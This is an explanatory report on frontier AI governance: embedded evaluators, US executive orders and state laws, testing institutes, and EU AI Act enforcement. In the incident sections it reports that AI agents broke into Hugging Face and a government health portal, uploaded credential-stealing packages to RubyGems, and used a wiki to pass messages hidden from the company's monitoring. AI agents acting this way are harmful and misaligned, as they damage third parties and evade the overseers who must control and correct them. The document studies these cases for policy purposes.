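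Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group.

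METR is a better test of the pledge. On 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each, such as one large training run for METR |
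| Staff and time | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months from Apollo; six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data and documents; no access to Slack, where staff exchange messages |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Limited; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it has not approved |
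| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can dispute this publicly | OpenAI can remove confidential information; Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* is the main source for the details of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less than METR does. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

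OpenAI calls its scheme a first phase in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the deal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its task as examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. These projects are useful, but thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

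Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

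More time would help. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents whose work was often wrong or hard to understand.

Outside reviewers have already published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. In May METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the company's first Risk Report under version 3 did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a finding could have led to a dispute over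 whether to pause under the old policy, whereas version 3 allows development to continue while METR and Anthropic disagree in public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how much a company can still withhold. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. McCandlish also said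 that the project began before the September pledge and was separate from it.

### What rivals copy

Published frameworks have spread furthest. They take little effort to write, anyone can see which companies lack one, and a company can usually adopt one without delaying a model. Biological filters cost more to run and annoy some customers, but a company can install them and still release its model. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Neither company had to slow down to take part. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were as well aligned as its own or better.

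Access for evaluators has spread only in part. Altman could match Amodei's promise in a day, but it is harder for the public to see how much access evaluators then get. The law may also explain some of the spread, because a company that expects compulsory audits has a reason to practise, whatever Anthropic does. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. Google DeepMind has already taken part in a pilot in which it could not see the outside evaluator's test prompts.

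Companies do accept delays, but a willingness to stop for long while rivals continue has not spread. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He did not link either delay to anything a competitor had done. Protection against state-backed hackers has not spread from Anthropic either, because Anthropic could not achieve it.

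Karnofsky used to expect a race to the top in which companies would compete over the wording of their policies and then behave better as a result. He now has the more modest expectation that companies with committed staff will do good work and their rivals will match the parts that outsiders can see. OpenAI's response to the September pledge fits this almost exactly. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will show whether OpenAI is moving towards the terms that METR has at Anthropic. A founder can reasonably hope to influence rivals in this way, but making them accept a long delay would probably take a law or a binding agreement.

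## What can one person change from inside a national or state government?

A law can make every developer accept a delay that none would accept alone. No single official can make a law, but officials and legislators each contribute at particular stages. A new government can quickly undo much of their work.

### How a federal policy gets made

Somebody first has to get the subject onto the president's agenda, which often takes an outside event. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The news alarmed officials and helped turn the White House towards some safety measures, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An adviser can rarely cause such an event but can have a proposal ready when one happens.

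Dean Ball drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he explains that the job matters because agencies send in contradictory comments, and the person who "holds the pen" decides which to accept.

Every agency with a stake in the policy also has to approve the text, a step officials call clearance. Agencies often improve a draft, but they can also weaken or delay it. Some officials use procedure tactically. Ball had two hours to clear some documents, without the background he needed to judge them. He says officials sometimes classify a discussion as top secret to limit who can attend.

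Agencies then have to carry out the policy with their own staff and money. Suppose an adviser wants AI companies to report any theft of a model's weights. After a theft occurs, she persuades the chief of staff and writes a one-paragraph requirement. The Justice Department narrows the definition of theft, and the intelligence agencies ask to keep the reports secret. The Commerce Department then needs months to write a rule and collect public comments, and it may never finish if an election comes first.

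### Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration began with promises from AI companies, which carried no penalties if broken. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed at the White House to have inside and outside experts test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share what they learned about risks. Eight more companies joined in September.

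President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs tasks that seriously threaten security or public health well, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to the product.

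The order mainly required companies to report to the government, and they did not need permission to train or release a model. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of such models tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times outside estimates of the number used to train GPT-4.

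Most of the order assigned agencies tasks, such as writing guidelines for testing, appointing chief AI officers and hiring specialists. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who had joined the White House in 2021, helped lead this work as special adviser for AI in the chief of staff's office. In *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he said that the administration had done "100 percent of those deliverables on time". He added that the government moves much faster when the chief of staff cares about something.

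Officials can finish their tasks on time without changing what companies do. Buchanan said the government had "very little control over what companies put out". Private companies paid for frontier AI, whereas the Defense Department had paid for earlier revolutionary technologies, such as nuclear weapons and the early internet, so officials understood those technologies and could shape them.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule, so the order's main requirement for companies ended after less than 15 months.

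Six weeks earlier Buchanan had predicted "far more continuity than not". He was partly right, as agencies kept their chief AI officers and the testing institute that Biden's Commerce Department had set up survived under a new name. In his last weeks in office Buchanan also worked on power supply for data centres, and Biden signed an order offering federal land for data centres. Trump revoked that order too, but in September 2025 the Energy Department asked companies to propose data centres at its Idaho laboratory site, each with a security plan.

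Buchanan may have had more influence through export controls on advanced chips, which the Biden administration first imposed in October 2022 to hold back China's AI industry. The controls were binding from the start and lasted longer than the order, but the Trump administration rescinded Biden's last and broadest chip rule, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had yet shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House leaders of both parties now support writing chip restrictions into the annual defence bill, where a later president could not revoke them with a signature.

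### Fellowships and the charge of donor influence

Governments find it hard to hire people like Buchanan. Federal hiring takes about 100 days on average, and most senior civil servants earn less than $200,000, a fraction of what frontier developers pay. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies get around this by borrowing staff from universities and non-profits. Fellowships can also bring in experts. TechCongress places technical specialists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people who know about AI or biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

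Critics say these routes let donors choose who writes policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes the case against Buchanan. He worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, used the 1970 act to bring him into the White House. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

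Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that such fellows might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". Horizon had faced a similar charge in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money supported AI fellows in important congressional offices. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Open Philanthropy had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked.

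Buchanan responds that he followed every ethics rule and took direction only from Biden and senior White House staff. He also points out that Trump has used the same act to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself accepts that these ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's views.

The evidence that donors controlled Buchanan is weak. Georgetown paid his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. When the chip controls began, Anthropic had no product on sale, and politicians in both parties wanted to slow China's progress in AI.

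A subtler version of the charge, and a harder one to answer, is that donors can decide which experts get trained years before a government needs them, and tend to support people who already share their concerns. When officials want AI specialists, many of the candidates will think alike, even if nobody tells them what to think. Ethics rules do not address this, but higher public salaries or a wider range of funders might. The problem is not limited to one party. Trump's first AI advisers in his second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors.

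### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump called for an AI Action Plan to replace it. The job went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which controls no agency budgets and cannot give agencies orders. By Ball's account, it had 25 to 30 staff, compared with about 150 under Biden. Ball, who had written about AI policy before joining the office in spring 2025, drafted most of the plan.

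Political appointees have to show loyalty before they start. Ball says every administration checks for this, but this one also tested whether candidates could predict the president's position on an issue they had never discussed with him, and defend their prediction. An appointee who disagrees with the president on something important therefore has to lie, stay quiet or find an argument the president would accept.

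Ball had unusual freedom in how he got agencies to clear the plan because it only made recommendations. It contains more than 90, grouped under several dozen objectives. He sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it, so he ran 20 to 40 small negotiations at once instead of asking the whole government to comment on everything. This reduced leaks and objections. He also used an AI model to predict what agencies would object to, and visited their leaders in person. The draft was about three-quarters finished by late April, and he spent most of the time until its publication on 23 July winning support for it.

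Ball was also lucky. In late May Marco Rubio, who was running both the National Security Council and the State Department, reorganised the council's staff, and much of its work on AI passed to Ball by default.

Ball had to drop a section on farming because he had no time to develop proposals he believed in. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to come up with new policy, and he had done most of his research before taking the job. He also could not make agencies act. The plan calls for intelligence agencies to monitor China's leading AI developers, but Ball had barely worked with those agencies and thought someone with long-standing contacts there should take over. He left within weeks of the plan's publication, although he thought carrying it out would be harder than writing it.

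His account is that of an author who is proud of his work and left on good terms. He says the administration avoided the turf wars of its predecessors, but he accepts that this may have been because it was new. What happened to four of the plan's recommendations gives a more independent, if partial, check:

- **Exports of American AI.** On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), to help companies sell chips, software and models abroad as packages. A programme followed. But when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Ball said this showed that the strategy behind it was "no longer relevant to decision makers", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).
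- **Response to AI incidents.** In October 2026 three agencies published ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the three, presents them as progress on the plan, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes.
- **Data centres on federal land.** The Energy Department's request for proposals in Idaho came less than two months after the plan.
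- **Enforcement of chip controls.** The plan called for stricter enforcement. According to the New York Times, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman says the department followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, after the company had become part of a public scandal.

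Four recommendations out of more than 90 are too few to estimate a success rate. But in these cases the agencies did more when the plan matched work they already wanted to do, and less when a cabinet secretary had other priorities. Ball had expected this. He thinks a recommendation lasts only while enough people in the White House care about it, and that deadlines and presidential visits are the best ways to keep officials working on it.

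### The 2026 order on testing models

Even when officials have done everything right, a few people with access to the president can also stop the signing of an order that took months to draft and clear. In late May 2026 the White House had an order on testing advanced AI models ready to sign and had invited company leaders to the Oval Office. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks objected overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". The order that Trump signed on 2 June was very similar apart from the shorter testing period.

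The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count. Developers can then offer the government access to a model before they release it even to other trusted partners.

Trump's testing scheme is voluntary and covers only hacking, whereas Biden's order required developers to hand over their test results and also covered biological weapons and loss of control. Still, 16 months after revoking Biden's order as a burden on innovation, the Trump administration was asking to test models before release. Officials who had preserved the expertise in the meantime could help.

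In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review under its secret framework without revealing its test methods. Export controls on encryption have used published key lengths in this way for decades. Without public criteria, she writes, the outcome depends on relationships and often on politics.

Relationships mattered that June. Amazon's concerns about Anthropic's safeguards went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been out of favour until he signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios also reports that Bessent clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over how to respond to AI. Ball had noticed a year earlier that, below the most senior ranks, people cared less about an adviser's title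 than about whether others wanted him in meetings.

### State legislators

Legislators do not depend on a president's favour, and the statutes they pass last until someone repeals them or a court strikes them down. But legislators need votes and a governor's signature, and they usually have to make concessions to get both.

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their largest models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before the final vote, the legislature removed a planned regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it, and limited the state's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even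 though a small model in a sensitive setting could be more dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts what California should do instead. The group's leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee. The group recommended openness, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along those lines. He also dropped a requirement for outside audits that would have started in 2030. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

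In New York, Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former software engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of the text, including the ban, with language from SB 53.

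| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as agreed (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations that have annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same companies as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; a new state office oversees the companies |
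| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computing, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The cuts greatly reduced the penalties. If the computing for a model's training cost $1 billion, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost its developer $100 million. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. SB 53 also leaves each company to write the framework it must follow. But a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework, because a false statement about its compliance now violates state law.

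Bores changed less than he proposed in the original text of the RAISE Act. California law would have required the same large developers to publish their frameworks even if New York had done nothing. His act requires faster incident reports than California's, creates a dedicated office and gives a second large state an interest in defending such rules.

Wiener's influence now reaches beyond California. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in June 2026 it named SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as models for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal would also override the state laws. If Congress did that before federal testers had working methods, neither the state nor the federal system would function for a time. Representative Lori Trahan is reportedly rewriting her own bill so that it would override only state laws weaker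 than the federal one. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves her chances, but the president could still veto the bill.

### Building a testing institute

An official can also build an organisation that outlasts the policy behind it. In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth to chair a new taskforce with £100 million to spend. Hogarth was a technology investor who had publicly called for a slower race to powerful AI. He reported that the responsible department had one employee with experience of frontier AI research when he arrived. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

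Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as the technology secretary, so his team could move faster than most new public bodies. AISI also pays technical staff well above normal civil service rates, advertising salaries of up to about £145,000. That is far below what AI companies offer, but it attracted people such as Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, who became its chief scientist. AISI has continued through a change of government, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

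AISI's staff cannot block a release, but they can influence companies. They test models such as Claude Fable 5 before release and tell the developer about weaknesses while it can still fix them. They also wrote Inspect, free software for running AI tests, which other evaluators and some developers use.

The American institute, now called CAISI, began at almost the same time but has struggled much more. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic spends that much in about seven hours on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude, based on the estimate for early 2026. In February 2025, the new administration dismissed thousands of recent recruits, including some of the AI specialists whom Biden's order had brought into government.

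CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has been acting director since. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Ball's former boss at OSTP. AP found that critics of such a change fear political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

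Britain's institute can at least publish what it finds, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why. A tester who can neither block a model nor tell the public about it can influence only the developer and other officials, and outsiders cannot check whether either of them listened.

More legal power would not help much without more staff. OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI testing compulsory before release, but a developer could go ahead whatever the result, or if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

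## What can be changed through the European Union, the United Nations and other international bodies?

A state law or a US export order works only on companies within one government's reach, but an AI model can do harm in any country. International bodies cover more of the world, though most have much less power. The EU can give companies orders and fine them. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and those states then have to make their own companies comply. Summits, scientific panels and most UN bodies can only inform governments or bring them together.

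What one person can do depends on the body. In the European Union, an outside expert can draft the detailed rules that put a law into practice, and an official can decide which company to question first. In treaty talks, a negotiator can offer or refuse a concession for a state, and the head of the secretariat can propose a compromise when the states cannot agree. The chair of a scientific report helps decide what ministers will read as established fact.

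### How thirteen experts wrote the EU's code

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Lawmakers first wrote it for AI systems built for a particular purpose, and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

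The Act does not specify how to do all this. European standards bodies may take three years to write technical standards, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice in the meantime. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it obeys the Act.

Thirteen experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Nine of them led the work on the safety chapter, which contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake each chaired a working group. Of the vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded Britain's AISI and Alexander Zacherl had joined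 it very early. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the drafting process, attributes the success of that process largely to its reliance on experts, because so few people know how to manage the risks of frontier models.

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025. The European Commission counted 354 written comments on the first draft alone. Four of the changes show what was in dispute:

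- **Which risks count.** The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second and third split the risks into a main group and a group that companies only had to consider, which included threats to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcome the end of this split in the final text. Some of it remains, however. Every signatory must assess weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but each company works out for itself whether other risks are systemic.
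- **Security.** The third draft required companies to protect their models against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, a level defined by the research organisation RAND. In the final text each company sets and justifies its own goal, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) explains.
- **Whistleblowers.** The final text no longer contains a separate commitment to protect them. It mentions not retaliating against staff only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk.
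- **Outside evaluation.** This requirement survived. Independent evaluators must test a new model with systemic risk unless it is about as safe as one that already complies.

Torchio and Goodgeri cite a campaign group's finding that AI companies had privileged access to the Commission, and report that the US government also tried to influence the text. Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament objected that nobody had consulted Parliament on the late changes, although most AI companies had reportedly seen the full final draft. An industry association complained that the code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

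Like Dean Ball in Washington, the chairs did the drafting but needed others to accept the result. The changes on security and whistleblowers made the code easier for companies to sign. If the chairs had insisted on the RAND level, some developers might have refused to sign. No AI company had reached that level as of September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

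Most of the large Western developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI is on the list. The AI Act still applies to all of these companies if they offer models in the EU.

### What the Commission can do with its new powers

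The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps the office can take. It first demands documents. If they are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model, with access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk or, in the worst case, to take the model off the market.

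Before it evaluates a model or orders changes, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. An official who negotiates well at this stage can change what a frontier developer does without years in court.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 matches that of the first half, 3% of its revenue for the year will be about $1 billion. That is roughly a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

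There are two important limits. Tech Policy Press notes that developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Signatories also don't have to give the AI Office a full report on a model's risks until they release it, so the office may know little about a model that a company has used internally for months. Torchio and Goodgeri want companies to send interim reports during development.

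The office is also understaffed. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's AISI, which has no power to impose fines, already had 250 employees in 2025.

The AI Office used its powers for the first time on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

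OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). On 6 November it sent more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

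The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said it had so far only asked for information. Four months of questions without a fine is not unusual. The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023 and opened a case against X within months, but it fined nobody in the first year. A case against either company would annoy President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

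### Which incidents do companies have to report?

As of July 2025, only the EU and China required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own rules. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but lawyers disagree about what counts as serious and which models the duty covers.

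The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers and copied its passwords, the developer could argue that nothing on the list had happened.

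The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents that companies must report. Under the code, a company must send a first report within two days if its model disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. But neither document binds the courts, so a company could challenge this wider reading of the law.

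The other dispute is about models that a company has not released. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that this made the whole incident reportable. An incident that involved only internal models would be a harder case.

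Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research gives the Commission no authority over testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the office will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but will if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Only the EU's courts can settle the question.

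OpenAI has not treated its incidents consistently. The following details come from LawAI, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*:

| Incident in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| A disused German wiki, spring | Wrote about 18,000 posts over two months, partly to pass messages to one another | Yes, but the Commission will not say when |
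| RubyGems, a library of free software, May | Uploaded hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials | No formal report |
| An Australian government health portal, June | Broke into the portal | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents took part in breaking into its systems | Yes |

Another weakness is that the code's deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. In the wiki case, outside researchers discovered what the agents were doing, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed. Hugging Face likewise announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

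Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Lisbon in November that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Some changes need no new law. LawAI suggests that the AI Office amend its guidelines to cover attacks by models and some near misses, and promise to treat companies as acting in good faith if they report everything. Aviation regulators go further and protect people who report mistakes from punishment. A few lawyers in the AI Office could draft such a change to the guidelines, and it would apply to every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

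### Summits, scientific reports and the UN

Outside the EU, almost everything governments have agreed on frontier AI is voluntary. One exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, lets them choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and does not require them to cover national security.

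The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm but were not required to do anything about it. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The promise is not legally binding, but it may be another reason, besides Anthropic's example, why frontier safety frameworks spread.

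The host government decides what a summit is about, and later hosts had other interests. Chesterman writes that many people at the 2025 Paris summit thought it was more like a trade show than a meeting about managing AI. India then emphasised AI's impact and how countries share its benefits. An official who plans a summit can strongly influence that meeting, but the next host can drop the subject.

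The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and whose second full edition came out in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and does not recommend policies, so no government has to respond. But the chair and lead writers decide how to describe disputed evidence. For example, they may have to judge whether a test in which a model deceived people is good evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Officials in countries without their own specialists may have few other sources to rely on.

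The UN has set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members first met in July 2026, according to Chesterman, and issued a brief that September. The General Assembly told the panel to inform policy without prescribing it, so the brief doesn't oblige anyone to act. The panel's advantage over Bengio's report is that it answers to all UN members, including the roughly 100 states that had no part in the main international AI initiatives.

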